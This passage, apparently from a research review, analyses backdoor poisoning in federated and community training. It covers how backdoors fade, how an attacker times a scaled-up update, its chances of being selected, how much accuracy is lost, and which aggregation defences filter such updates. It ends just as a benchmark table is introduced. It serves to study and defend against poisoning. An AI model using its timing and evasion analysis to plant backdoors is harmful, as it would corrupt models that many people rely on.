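Lower starting strength represents dilution, and faster fading represents overwriting. With slow fading and a 50% threshold, dilution cuts the lifespan by almost three quarters, from 68 rounds to 18. With a 20% threshold, it cuts the lifespan by only about a third. Two researchers studying the same backdoor could disagree about how much dilution matters just because they chose different thresholds. Real backdoors don't fade this smoothly, but the counts in *STAIN-FL* (August 2026) show that measured lifespans depend strongly on the threshold in practice too.

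*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* introduces an attack designed to survive later honest training and compares it with a standard one. In both cases, the attacker poisoned 100 rounds scattered at random over the first 500, contributing 100 of the run's 20,000 updates, and the server limited the size of each update. At the end of training, the new attack still had a success rate of 60%, compared with 20% for the standard one. Only the new backdoor survived by a 50% threshold, but both survived by a 10% threshold, and training ended before their lifespans at that threshold could be measured.

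This result also shows that the effect of early poisoning does not always disappear. Even the standard attack kept a fifth of its effect through all the honest training after round 500. But the attacker had poisoned 100 rounds, so the experiment does not show that the effect of poisoning a single early round would last as long.

The same paper also measures durability as the average success rate after the last poisoned round. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker took part in 30 rounds in a row, the new attack raised this average from 63.7% to 68.0% with unevenly divided data and from 71.0% to 77.8% with evenly divided data. The average needs no threshold, but it doesn't show how the success rate changed over time. A backdoor that always works for the first half of the period and never works after that has the same average as one that works half the time throughout.

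*Neurotoxin* (2022), another attack designed for persistence, roughly doubled the lifespan of existing backdoors in its original experiments. When *DOPA* (2025) retested it, its advantage depended on how often the server selected the attacker. A method that prolongs a backdoor when the attacker participates regularly may therefore help much less when the attacker participates only once. Claims about persistence need to state the attack schedule as well as the threshold.

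### The server's learning rate

The server's learning rate also affects how long a backdoor lasts, because it applies to honest and poisoned updates alike. Dao and colleagues found that a high rate makes the model both learn and forget a backdoor faster.

A higher learning rate is less favourable to a single-shot attacker who knows the rate. Full model replacement already adjusts the scaling factor to cancel the effect of the learning rate, so a higher rate does not make the planted backdoor stronger. It does give honest updates more influence in the same round and every later round, so the averaging rule implies that it should increase both dilution and overwriting. A higher rate mainly helps attackers plant a backdoor when they leave their updates unscaled or scale them by a fixed amount.

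The server chooses the rate mainly to make training work, so it can't always use a high rate as a defence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that tasks like CIFAR-10 need a lower rate to converge, while a system with very many registered users needs a higher one for individual updates to have any effect.

The learning rate also makes it hard to compare backdoor lifespans between systems. The rates in the 2018 image and text experiments differed so much that twenty rounds of honest training changed the models by very different amounts. Researchers who report lifespans in rounds also need to give the server's learning rate and, ideally, the typical size of an honest update.

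### Poisoning a model once and then updating it

Li and colleagues' experiments on one-time data poisoning show how the effect of poisoning fades when training doesn't use federated averaging. The attacker altered the training data for either the original model or its first update.

The limit they proved for simpler models, on how many steps of clean training bring the poisoned model within a distance ε of the clean one, is

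αγ / (ε(ασₚ + (1 − α)σ_b))

Here α is the poisoned share of the data, γ caps the curvature of the error on poisoned data, and σₚ and σ_b are the minimum curvatures for poisoned and clean data. If the two minimum curvatures are equal, the limit is proportional to α, so raising the poisoned share from 5% to 10% would double it.

To test real networks, the researchers trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and updated each one 15 times. They imitated changes in real data by rotating the MNIST digits another four degrees at each update, or by gradually shifting the colours of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They tested three kinds of backdoor and counted how many clean updates, up to a maximum of 14, each one survived with a success rate above 50%. Each update is a whole period of further training, so these counts are not comparable with rounds of federated learning.

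The networks did not follow the formula in every respect. Increasing the share of poisoned data made the backdoor last longer up to a point, but increasing it further shortened the backdoor's life, eventually to zero. Li and colleagues could not explain this. More noticeable triggers survived longer, so the attacker has to choose between a lasting backdoor and a trigger that is hard to see. Larger changes in the clean data sped up forgetting because the model had to change more to fit them.

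Backdoors from the original training usually survived longer than those from the first update. This is compatible with the federated results, in which early poisoning did not work better, because the original model was already mature when the poisoning stopped. It trained on the poisoned data until it reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99% on MNIST, and only then did clean updates begin. A model backdoored in an early federated round still has most of its learning ahead of it. Li and colleagues suggest that full training also spreads the backdoor more widely through the network, which makes it harder for later updates to remove.

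The model's owner can speed up forgetting by raising its own learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. When Li and colleagues raised this rate from 0.005 to 0.5, no backdoor survived a single update, but ordinary accuracy after 15 updates fell from 99% to 91% on MNIST and from 92% to 60% on CIFAR-10. A schedule that raised the rate steeply and then lowered it again within each update removed the backdoor in one update in most cases, and accuracy after 15 updates was still 99% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10. Training for longer at the original rate was less reliable than this schedule and took more computation.

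These results suggest that owners who update their models anyway could remove some backdoors with little extra work. The researchers did not test the schedule in federated learning, where participants do the training and a malicious one can ignore the prescribed rate.

While a model owner waits for a backdoor to fade, it may become harder to find but still work about half the time. Some detection tools look for a small change to the input that makes a model give the same answer almost every time, so they may miss a backdoor that clean training has weakened to a 50% success rate. When Li and colleagues lowered the success rate required by one such tool, Neural Cleanse, to 50%, clean models had an average suspicion score of 2.27, which is above the tool's threshold of 2 for flagging a backdoor.

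## Can an attacker choose the round at all?

A participant in a large federated system usually cannot choose its round, because the server selects participants at random for each one. Once selected, an attacker can only attack in that round or behave honestly and hope to be selected again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the server cannot control the timing either, because it does not know which participants are malicious. Members of a small consortium or a training pipeline have far more freedom to choose, because they take part throughout.

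### The chance of a late turn

Suppose the server picks m of its n participants uniformly at random in every round. The chance that it picks a particular participant is m/n per round, and the chance that it passes over that participant R times in a row is (1 − m/n)^R. An attacker who controls one participant therefore gets at least one turn in the last R rounds with probability

1 − (1 − m/n)^R

The table applies this formula to the 2018 image and text experiments and to a mobile system of the size Sun and colleagues consider realistic.

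| System | Participants | Picked per round | Chance of a turn in the last 20 rounds | Chance of a turn in the last 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image experiment | 100 | 10 | 88% | Almost 100% |
| Text experiment | 83,293 | 100 | 2.4% | 70% |
| Mobile system | 10 million | 1,000 | 0.2% | 9.5% |

The attacker may not need a turn so close to the end. In the text experiment, backdoors tended to last if the attacker planted them after round 1,000 of 10,000. If any of the remaining 9,000 rounds would do, a single participant had a better than 99.99% chance of being selected for at least one. Random selection therefore hardly protected the model, even though the attacker couldn't pick a particular round.

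In the mobile system, a single phone would have only a 59% chance of getting a turn in 9,000 rounds. An attacker with seven phones would have a 50% chance of getting at least one turn in 1,000 rounds, and an attacker with 30 phones would have a 95% chance.

An attacker who declines a turn may not get another. In the image experiment, the chance of another turn is 88% with 20 rounds left but only 41% with five left. Even an attacker who knew which turn would be its last might have to act well before training ends. In a long training run, an average of n/m − 1 rounds follow a participant's last turn, which is nine rounds in the image experiment and about 830 in the text experiment. A backdoor inserted on that turn would have to last through all of those rounds.

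Random selection is a bigger obstacle to attacks that need several turns. Liu and colleagues criticize the attack in which four participants each contribute part of a backdoor for this reason, because all four have to act within a fairly short period. The chance that four particular participants all get a turn is about 18% within ten rounds in a system like the image experiment, and below 0.02% within 100 rounds in one like the text experiment.

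### Fixed schedules in experiments

Researchers often avoid this uncertainty by letting the attacker act at fixed intervals. Sun and colleagues got similar results from fixed intervals and random selection. But when their fixed schedule put one attacker in every round, random selection would put none in over a third of rounds and two or more in about a quarter. They used fixed intervals for the rest of their analysis, partly to give the attacker an extra advantage and partly because fixed intervals made it easier to see which rounds contained an attack.

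The two schedules can give similar results for repeated attacks because lucky and unlucky rounds average out. A single-shot attack uses only one round, and whether that round comes near convergence, early in training or not at all depends on the draw. An experiment that plants a backdoor in a chosen late round therefore measures the result for a lucky attacker. A full estimate of the risk would also include the probability that the attacker is drawn in such a round.

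*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* argues that late model replacement is effective but less realistic than repeated poisoning, and that it typically requires precise control over aggregation. This overstates what the attacker needs, since controlling a single participant was enough in the 2018 experiments.

To attack late in training, an attacker has to be picked for a late round, and how hard that is depends on the system. In the 2026 paper's simulations, the server picked 40 of 300 participants at random in each round, so a single malicious participant would have had a 94% chance of being picked at least once in the last 20 rounds. Doubting that an attacker could get a late round is much more reasonable for a system with ten million phones.

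### Selection in real systems

Real systems do not pick phones uniformly. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trained models for its keyboard app, Gboard. A phone could take part only if it met conditions such as charging and having an unmetered connection. Google also used a timer to make each phone wait between turns, because limiting how often a phone contributes makes it easier to guarantee its owner's privacy.

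For the models that suggest the next word, a phone had to wait 48 to 144 hours between turns. Training lasted 530 to 3,600 rounds, and the maximum number of turns per phone was two to eight, depending on the model. The Brazilian Portuguese model, for example, could draw on an estimated 16.6 million phones, and each could take part at most three times in 3,600 rounds, with at least 909 rounds between turns. An attacker with one compromised phone would have had few chances to take part and could not have spread an attack over neighbouring rounds.

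These limits apply to phones that follow the rules. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes a general version of the waiting rule in which each participant keeps track of its own last turn. Xu and colleagues state their privacy guarantee only for well-behaved participants. A compromised phone might ignore the timer, so unless the server also enforces the limit, it is weaker protection against poisoning than it appears from the figures.

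Newer figures from Google show that participation can be uneven. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines a Japanese keyboard model that trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, only 8.5 million (24%) contributed, while uniform random selection would have reached about 42%. Some of the gap may come from phones that had no suitable data or could not finish the work, but the server was also more likely to select phones that were available often, or at times when few others were.

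For an attacker, m/n is therefore only an average. Tolpegin and colleagues warned in 2020 that malicious participants could gain influence by being available when honest ones were not. In their label-flipping experiments, attacks that began at round 75 did more damage when malicious participants were more likely to be selected, provided that at least a tenth of all participants were malicious. With fewer attackers, the higher chance of selection made little difference. Greater availability gives a single-shot attacker a better chance of being selected, but the server still decides the round.

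Some servers choose participants by the quality of their data or updates instead of at random. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) warns that this creates a different weakness, because malicious participants can try to look like better candidates.

Google's newer system gives participants almost no control over the timing. Phones first upload their training data in encrypted form. A program then runs all the rounds on protected server hardware, which hides the data even from the company running it. Daly and colleagues describe one training run in which the system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. The program scheduled 3,000 rounds of 6,500 uploads each, so each upload was used in only one or two rounds.

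This design also removes a single-shot attacker's main tool, scaling up an update, because phones no longer calculate updates. A malicious participant can still upload poisoned data, but it would be one of 6,500 contributions in each round that used it. So far, Google has used the system for models with up to 10 million weights, which is small by current standards.

### Small consortia and pipelines

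Organisations such as hospitals and banks also use federated learning. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), they may take part in every round of a training task, whereas a phone will probably take part only once. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) says a consortium of such organisations typically has two to 100 members, each expected to take part from start to finish.

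In that case m equals n, and the selection formula gives 100% for any number of rounds. A malicious member can attack in any round. It also receives the shared model every round, so it can measure accuracy and wait until training has nearly converged. The evidence that backdoors inserted late last longer is therefore more worrying for a consortium than for a large mobile system, where the attacker has to wait to be selected.

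Common test set-ups don't closely match either consortia or phone networks. The 2018 image experiment had 100 participants, as many as a large consortium, but selected only ten per round, as a phone network would. A real consortium of that size would probably include all 100 in every round, so an attacker could choose any round.

Pipeline training gives a malicious participant similar freedom. In experiments by Ersoy and colleagues, the attacker controlled one of the model's four stages throughout training, so it could alter that stage at any step without first being selected. The researchers had it do so at regular intervals. But an attacker that takes part in every step may still not know which step will be the last.

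### A model of planting and fading

An attacker who gets a turn still fails if the backdoor fades before the owner releases the model. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, from July 2026, models both problems together as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. As before, p is the chance that a malicious trainer performs a step, and τ is the number of malicious steps needed to plant the backdoor. The chosen trainer updates the model directly, without averaging. A malicious trainer can decide whether to poison its step but not when that step comes.

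The model also uses q = 1 − p, the chance of an honest step, and π, the number of honest steps in a row for which a planted backdoor keeps its attack success rate at or above a chosen threshold. Once the backdoor is working, or "live", the model counts the honest steps since the last malicious one. Another malicious step resets the count to zero, while π + 1 honest steps in a row push the success rate below the threshold. The backdoor has still not gone completely, and under the model's assumptions one more malicious step could make it live again.

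If malicious trainers poison every step they get, a live backdoor stays live for an expected

(1 − q^(π+1)) / (p·q^(π+1))

steps. The expected wait before it becomes live again is 1/p steps in the attacker's best case, where honest steps leave partial progress intact, and 1/p^τ steps in the worst case, where a single honest step erases it. The long-run chance that the backdoor is live is the expected live time divided by the sum of the live time and the wait.

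When τ is 1, the wait is 1/p in both cases, and the long-run chance simplifies to

1 − q^(π+1)

More directly, a backdoor that needs only one malicious step is live unless all of the last π + 1 steps were honest, which has probability q^(π+1). This is the selection formula with p in place of m/n and π + 1 in place of R. A backdoor that lasts longer can still be live even if the attacker's last turn came earlier.

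To find realistic values, the researchers poisoned an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and set the threshold at 50%. They measured a τ of 2 and a π of 27. The table uses that π to compare the long-run chance that the backdoor is live under their two-step attack and under a hypothetical one-step attack that lasts equally long.

| Chance of a malicious trainer at each step | One step needed | Two steps needed, partial progress kept | Two steps needed, partial progress erased |
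|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 95% | 64% |
| 1% | 25% | 25% | 0.3% |

The first two results in each row are equal because, if honest training never erases partial progress, a faded backdoor needs only one malicious step to become active again. If honest training does erase progress, the attacker needs two turns in a row, which rarely happens when few trainers are malicious. In the paper's experiments, attack success fell between these two cases and moved towards the attacker's worst case as the share of honest trainers rose. Attackers therefore gain most from planting a backdoor in one step when few trainers are malicious.

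These percentages come from applying the formulas, because the paper's table covers other values of τ and π. That table also seems to contain an error. The column for the wait before a faded backdoor becomes live again gives the longer time needed to plant one from scratch. The table's long-run probabilities match the correct waiting times, so the mistake does not affect the paper's conclusions.

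The model is simplified in that it gives every backdoor the same lifespan, although backdoors planted near convergence tend to last longer. Fading is also less regular in practice. When half of the trainers were malicious, the chance that any given run of 28 steps was entirely honest was about one in 270 million, so a live backdoor should almost never have faded. Even so, the success rate dropped from time to time before recovering.

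A π of 27 also doesn't carry over to federated learning, because it comes from one type of network and an attack that poisoned batches of data. A scaled update can plant a backdoor in a single round (a τ of 1), but the backdoor may last anywhere from a few rounds to hundreds.

### Not knowing when training ends

An attacker who poisons only one step also has to guess when training will end. Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps, a backdoor needs one malicious step and π is 27. If the attacker picks the step at random, there is a 2.8% chance that it falls among the last 28, which it must for the backdoor to be still active when training ends.

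An attacker who knew when training would end, and which of their turns would be the last before then, could do far better than one who poisoned a random step. Only the most recent poisoned step matters for the final model, so poisoning just the last turn works as well as poisoning every turn. If 10% of steps go to malicious trainers, either approach gives a 95% chance of a live backdoor at the end, so one well-timed injection would achieve as much as roughly 100 spread over the whole run. If only 1% of steps go to malicious trainers, the chance is 25%, still about nine times as high as for a random step.

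The defence in the 2026 paper therefore depends on what it calls a blind horizon. The owner keeps the schedule and the total number of steps secret, and adds random audits. An attacker who knew when training would end could poison the final steps and leave honest trainers no time to undo the damage.

The paper presents this secrecy as natural when a central owner controls training. The exact last step could plausibly stay secret, but the general stage of training is harder to hide. Participants receive the current model, so they can test it and notice when it stops improving. They may also know how long similar models usually train. Xu and colleagues, for instance, reported that Google typically tests and deploys its keyboard models after several thousand rounds.

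Even a rough idea of when training will end helps the attacker. Suppose the attacker gets a turn and knows only that training will stop within the next 100 steps, with each step equally likely to be the last. Poisoning that turn gives a 28% chance of a live backdoor at the end, ten times the chance from poisoning a random step out of 1,000. In the model, if trusted participants take the last 28 steps, the backdoor's success rate falls below 50%, though a weakened backdoor may remain.

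A secret end date offers no protection if training never ends. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that participants may keep updating a converged model for as long as it is in use. A single-shot attacker then does not need to aim for a final version, because a backdoor planted in any round goes into a model that people are already using. Some participants may also start using a model before it converges if it is accurate enough for them, so an early backdoor could harm them even if it fades long before training is complete.

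## What does a single-round attack do to the model's ordinary accuracy?

A single scaled-up update can leave main-task accuracy almost unchanged or cut it by more than 40 percentage points. The loss seems to depend mostly on how well the attacker's data represents everyone else's and on how hard the main task is. Honest training usually restores most of the lost accuracy, but one image model was still far below its original accuracy 100 rounds later. Repeated poisoning with unscaled updates often lowers accuracy less, though few experiments compare the two approaches under the same conditions.

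### Two sources of damage

Planting a backdoor means changing weights that already help the model give correct answers, and some of those changes make its ordinary answers worse. Large networks usually have enough spare capacity for both tasks, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues see this as one reason backdoor attacks succeed.

Too many backdoors can use up the model's spare capacity. In *Act in Collusion* (Liu, Man and colleagues, 2024), several malicious participants each planted a different backdoor in the same image classifier. The backdoors kept working well with up to nine attackers. With 12 or 15, ordinary accuracy dropped substantially, and with 18 the model became almost useless. These attackers also scaled their updates, so competition between tasks may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

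Scaling itself lowers the model's ordinary accuracy because it magnifies everything in the update, including patterns specific to the attacker's narrow data that averaging would normally shrink. The shared model then resembles one that a single participant trained alone.

A single participant's local model can be very inaccurate. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10 model that was already 91% accurate, 28 of the 100 participants at least once submitted a local model with only 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. These participants were honest, but their data was unevenly divided between classes and they trained with a high learning rate. Averaging kept their local models from ruining the shared one.

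An attacker can train more gently, but it still needs enough varied data. To plant a backdoor triggered by altered pixels, the attacker in the same paper needed 20,000 ordinary images, while the average participant had 500. With less data, the attacker's model overfitted and classified most pictures as birds. An attacker limited to one participant's data might therefore reduce ordinary accuracy more than this experiment suggests.

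### How far accuracy falls

The smallest reported losses come from the next-word task. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had one participant plant ten backdoors in a single round. Every backdoor worked at least 90% of the time immediately afterwards, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%. The researchers considered this negligible because accuracy already fluctuated from round to round. If they meant percentage points, the model could have lost up to about a twentieth of its correct predictions, because it predicted only about one word in five correctly.

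This task suits the attacker because each backdoor concerns one sentence, and the attacker trained only the prediction of its last word, which left the rest of the model mostly unchanged. The model's accuracy did not collapse even when the attacker used a larger scaling factor than full replacement requires.

Image models can lose more accuracy. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 14 attackers each send one scaled update in a different round. Accuracy dipped while the updates were arriving and then recovered. When the researchers scaled the updates too far on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 10% and the backdoor also stopped working. The model eventually recovered, but recovery took longer with larger scaling factors. One likely reason for the difference is that many weights in the text model affect only particular words, while an image network uses most of its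 weights for every picture.

The largest losses occurred when participants held very different data. *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on four tasks. For face recognition, all the pictures of any one person went to a single participant, so the attacker had no pictures of most of the people the model had to recognise. An attack that changed the whole model lowered main-task accuracy by about 46.2 points. Accuracy fell by about 21.3 points in predicting loan status, where participants' data also differed. Losses were much smaller in detecting eye disease and malicious comments, where participants held similar data.

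The researchers also tested an attack that changed only a small part of the network. It reduced the accuracy loss to 21.4 points on face recognition and 4.3 points on loans. On the loan task, the backdoor still worked on 94% of trigger inputs, so most of the damage from the whole-model attack came from changes the backdoor did not need. This suggests that the attacker's narrow data did more harm there than competition between the backdoor and the ordinary loan task.

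For the whole-model attack, Shi and colleagues added two steps to the 2018 version to make the backdoor last longer. In a separate test on the eye-disease task, those steps lowered accuracy by less than one point, so they probably caused little of the loss.

### Timing and recovery

A scaled update should do less immediate damage near convergence. The model already performs the ordinary task well by then, so the attacker's local training changes less apart from adding the backdoor. Early in training, the attacker's model is still learning the ordinary task from the attacker's own data, and scaling amplifies the effect of that skewed learning on the shared model. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, attacks before convergence left the CIFAR-10 model with low accuracy that improved only slowly.

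Shi and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because later attacks left the final model less accurate on its ordinary task. But they measured accuracy at the end of training, so honest participants had less time to repair the damage from a late attack.

Accuracy can recover quickly because large errors produce large corrections in honest training. On the loan task, the 4.3-point loss from the smaller attack had shrunk to less than 1.1 points ten rounds later. Recovery may take longer if only a few participants hold the relevant examples. In the face-recognition task, only one participant had pictures of any given person. That system had just ten participants, but in a large one the server might not select the right participant for a long time.

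The depth and duration of a dip therefore need separate measurements. *DOPA* (2025) measures harm as the difference in average main-task accuracy between a 50-round attack and an attack-free run that starts from the same model. This controls for the starting point, but a brief collapse can have little effect on the average. Suppose a single update lowers accuracy by 40 points and each honest round then halves the remaining loss. The average loss over 50 rounds is only 1.6 points, less than if an attack lowered accuracy by a steady 2 points. Anyone who used the model immediately after the poisoned round would still get the full 40-point drop.

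### One scaled update or many unscaled ones

Nguyen and colleagues also measured main-task accuracy when the attacker sent one update scaled by 100 and when it sent unscaled updates in each of 200 rounds. They measured the single-shot results 100 rounds after the attack. The table gives averages over eight triggers, which they tested separately.

| Image collection | Main-task accuracy, one scaled update | Main-task accuracy, repeated updates | Attack success, one scaled update | Attack success, repeated updates |
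|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 82.3% | 87.5% | Near 0% | 99.4% |
| MNIST | 97.1% | 98.9% | Near 0% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.9% | 77.2% | Nearly 70% | 85.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 27.5% | 52.9% | Near 0% | 94.3% |

The single scaled update sharply lowered accuracy on all four collections in the round when it arrived. Accuracy then largely recovered on every collection except Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and is the hardest of the four. Repeated poisoning lowered accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet only slightly, so the model's accuracy there must have started at about 53% or higher. It was therefore still roughly 25 points below its starting level 100 honest rounds after the single-shot attack, even though the backdoor had almost disappeared.

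The single-shot attack left a more accurate model than repeated poisoning did on only one dataset, CIFAR-10, where the difference was 1.6 points. Its backdoor still worked on that dataset, but less reliably than the one from repeated poisoning.

Repeated poisoning can greatly reduce accuracy if the attackers also scale their updates. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had eight attackers, each with a different backdoor, take part for 100 rounds and then stop. The attackers split a scaling factor of 100 between them, which gave them enough combined influence to replace the model in every round. Afterwards, accuracy was 19.7% on CIFAR-10 and 14.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 76.2% and 38.3% when eight attackers sent unscaled updates. Scaling therefore seems to have caused most of the damage on CIFAR-10. The scaled attacks did much less damage on the easier datasets, where accuracy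 was 82.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 97.0% on MNIST.

This is an extreme case because eight of the ten participants in each round were permanent attackers, which left only two honest participants to repair the damage.

A series of single-shot attacks can also destroy a model's ordinary accuracy. When eight attackers each sent one scaled update, ten rounds apart, accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet ended at 0.5%, the same as guessing among 200 classes. The last attacker's backdoor appeared to work 99.3% of the time. A model that gave that attacker's chosen answer to almost every picture would produce both results, so the high success rate may reflect a broken model instead of a working backdoor. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures for this experiment are hard to use because the paper seems to have swapped them.

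### Gaps between injections

With several attackers, the gap between their injections may affect how much accuracy the model loses. *Act in Collusion* tested this with three attackers, each of whom planted a different backdoor and took part in three poisoned rounds. The attacks began after the model had converged. The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

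| Gap between injections | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 73.30% | 52.63% | 98.13% |
| 5 rounds | 74.87% | 53.72% | 98.36% |
| 10 rounds | 75.58% | 56.83% | 98.05% |
| Random | 72.20% | 53.35% | 99.07% |
| No attack | 77% | 72% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy was higher when the fixed gaps between attacks were wider. This was not true for the traffic signs, where the attacks did little damage at any gap. The researchers suggest that backdoors planted close together in time conflict. Each attacker trains the model to associate a different trigger with a different answer, so their updates can push the same weights in opposite directions.

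Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They reduced the conflict by having each attacker also train on a few examples of the others' backdoors, without changing the total number of poisoned examples per batch. The attackers' updates then pointed in more similar directions, and main-task accuracy rose on all three datasets (from 69.38% to 73.30% on CIFAR-10).

Wider gaps reduce conflict, but they also give honest participants more time to repair the model, which may be part of why they help. An attack with nine evenly spaced poisoned rounds takes 16 rounds from first to last with a gap of two, and 80 with a gap of ten. The experiment does not separate the effect of this extra repair time from that of reduced conflict.

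On CIFAR-10, accuracy also differed only modestly between the shortest and longest gaps, by 2.28 points. It varied more with which classes the attackers targeted, from 68.78% to 73.30%. These results mainly concern systems with several attackers, because a lone attacker's single backdoor has no others to conflict with.

### Making a fair comparison

Overall accuracy can hide serious damage to one class. The worst label-flipping attack tested by Tolpegin and colleagues cut the model's recognition of coats by 38 points. Coats are one of ten equally common classes in the dataset, so this drop alone would lower overall accuracy by less than four points. A backdoor that makes the model label certain cars as birds could also make it worse at recognising ordinary cars. Nguyen and colleagues and the two papers on multiple attackers measure main-task accuracy with a single overall figure, which would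 not reveal such damage.

A fair comparison of single-shot and repeated attacks would also give both the same total poisoned contribution, which researchers could measure in several ways. One is to add up the scaling factors. By that measure, the repeated attack in the table from Nguyen and colleagues contributed twice as much as the single-shot one (200 against 100), yet it left the model more accurate on three of the four collections. *Beyond Traditional Threats* instead compared its attack with an older one by matching the total number of pixels altered. Each of its 14 attackers poisoned fewer examples than each of the four attackers in the older one, and main-task accuracy recovered faster. But although the two attacks altered the same number of pixels, the newer one sent three and a half times as many scaled updates.

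The backdoors should also end up equally strong. Otherwise, an attack may appear harmless because it failed, or a damaging one may look worthwhile because nobody checked whether its backdoor survived. Researchers could adjust the attacks until they reach the same final attack success rate, then compare how much each one lowers the model's ordinary accuracy.

The participants' data should also be divided in the same way. Dao and colleagues found that studies of backdoor attacks differ widely in how unevenly they divide data, and the losses Shi and colleagues measured show how much this unevenness can matter.

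Choosing when to measure accuracy is harder. If researchers test the single-shot and repeatedly poisoned models in the same round, the single-shot model has usually had more rounds without poisoning to recover. If they wait the same number of rounds after each attack's last poisoned update, the repeatedly poisoned model has had more training overall. They could report accuracy at both points, along with how far it falls below that of an attack-free model trained for the same number of rounds.

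## Is one large poisoned update easier for the server to filter out?

One large update is usually easier to filter out, provided the server can read individual updates. Rules that limit or discard extreme values work well against a scaled-up update, but often let through small poisoned updates sent over many rounds. The main exception is a rule called Krum, which in one benchmark stopped repeated poisoning but not a single-shot attack by several participants. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server can't apply most of these rules when it is in use.

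### The size of an update

Model replacement multiplies the attacker's update, so an unusually large norm can be a warning sign. In Sun and colleagues' handwriting experiments, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2 in most rounds.

The simplest defence is norm clipping, in which the server shrinks any update whose norm exceeds a limit but keeps its direction. Fully replacing the shared model required the attacker to scale the update 30-fold, so to stay within a limit of 3, the backdoored model could differ from the shared model by a norm of only 0.1 before scaling. This limit stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy, even though one attacker took part in every round. A limit of 5 did not stop the attack on its own, but adding a small amount of random noise to the updates helped.

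Clipping limits how much each participant can contribute, so an attacker with only one round needs to control more participants in it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping and noise on their next-word task, with 1,000 participants in a round. The backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 50 of them. Limits strict enough to stop the attack made the model much less accurate, which didn't happen in the handwriting experiments. A limit that barely affects accuracy on one task may therefore reduce it much more on another.

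### Large and small updates under different rules

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two other rules, which replace the average. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values for each weight and averages the rest.

Suppose the server averages updates from ten participants in each round. Nine are honest, and in every round their updates for one weight run from −0.04 to 0.04 in steps of 0.01, so they cancel out. The tenth is an attacker who wants to raise the weight by 0.06 and can send either 0.60 once or 0.03 in each of 20 rounds. The table shows how far the weight moves if the clipping limit is 0.05 and the trimmed mean drops one value at each end.

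| Rule | One update of 0.60 | One update of 0.03 | Twenty updates of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.060 | 0.003 | 0.060 |
| Norm clipping | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.060 |
| Median | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.005 | 0.00375 | 0.075 |

All three defences remove more than 90% of the large update's effect. None reduces the effect of the small updates, and the median and trimmed mean increase it. The median depends on the order of the values, so adding a value of 0.03 at the upper end shifts it as far as adding 0.60. In real training, honest updates would vary and might push the weight back between rounds, so the totals in the last column are only illustrative.

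Yin and colleagues warned that malicious values of moderate size are hard to detect and can still do significant damage. They also proved that, for one class of learning problems, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than roughly

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

α is the malicious share of participants, n is the number of examples each participant holds, and m is the number of participants. Adding participants shrinks the second term but not the first. The first term is larger when participants hold little data, because honest updates then vary more and a moderately biased update is harder to distinguish from them. The proof assumes that everyone's data comes from the same source. In federated learning it usually doesn't, which probably makes malicious updates even harder to detect.

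Krum instead chooses one participant's entire update and discards the others. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed it in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) after proving that a single participant can dictate the result of any fixed weighted average. Their proof uses the same algebra as model replacement.

For each of the n updates in a round, Krum adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of malicious updates the server is meant to withstand. Krum then selects the update with the lowest total. It leaves distant updates out of each total because attackers could otherwise use a few extreme ones to shift the centre of the whole group towards another malicious update. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the updates with the lowest totals.

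With f set to 1 in the example above, Krum discards the attacker's update whether it is 0.60 or 0.03. At 0.60 it is far from all the others, and at 0.03 an honest update has closer neighbours.

### A benchmark of both schedules

The most direct comparison of single-shot and multi-shot attacks under these rules comes from the July 2025 version of the benchmark by Dao and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, they used 100 participants, ten of them malicious, and normally selected ten per round. The model had already trained for 2,000 rounds without an attack and reached about 74% accuracy. It then trained another 300 clean rounds under each defence before the attack began, because a new aggregation rule changes how a model learns.

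In the multi-shot attack, the malicious participants were randomly selected often enough over 300 rounds to send about 300 poisoned updates in total. In the single-shot attack, they all sent scaled updates in the same round. Both attacks used a fixed pattern of pixels as the trigger. The researchers repeated the comparison on handwriting from 3,550 participants, with 30 normally selected per round.

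The benchmark also covered FoolsGold, the geometric median (also known as RFA) and the robust learning rate. FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble one another. The geometric median finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The robust learning rate checks how many updates agree on the direction of change for each model parameter, and reverses the change if too few do.

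The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over 30 rounds.

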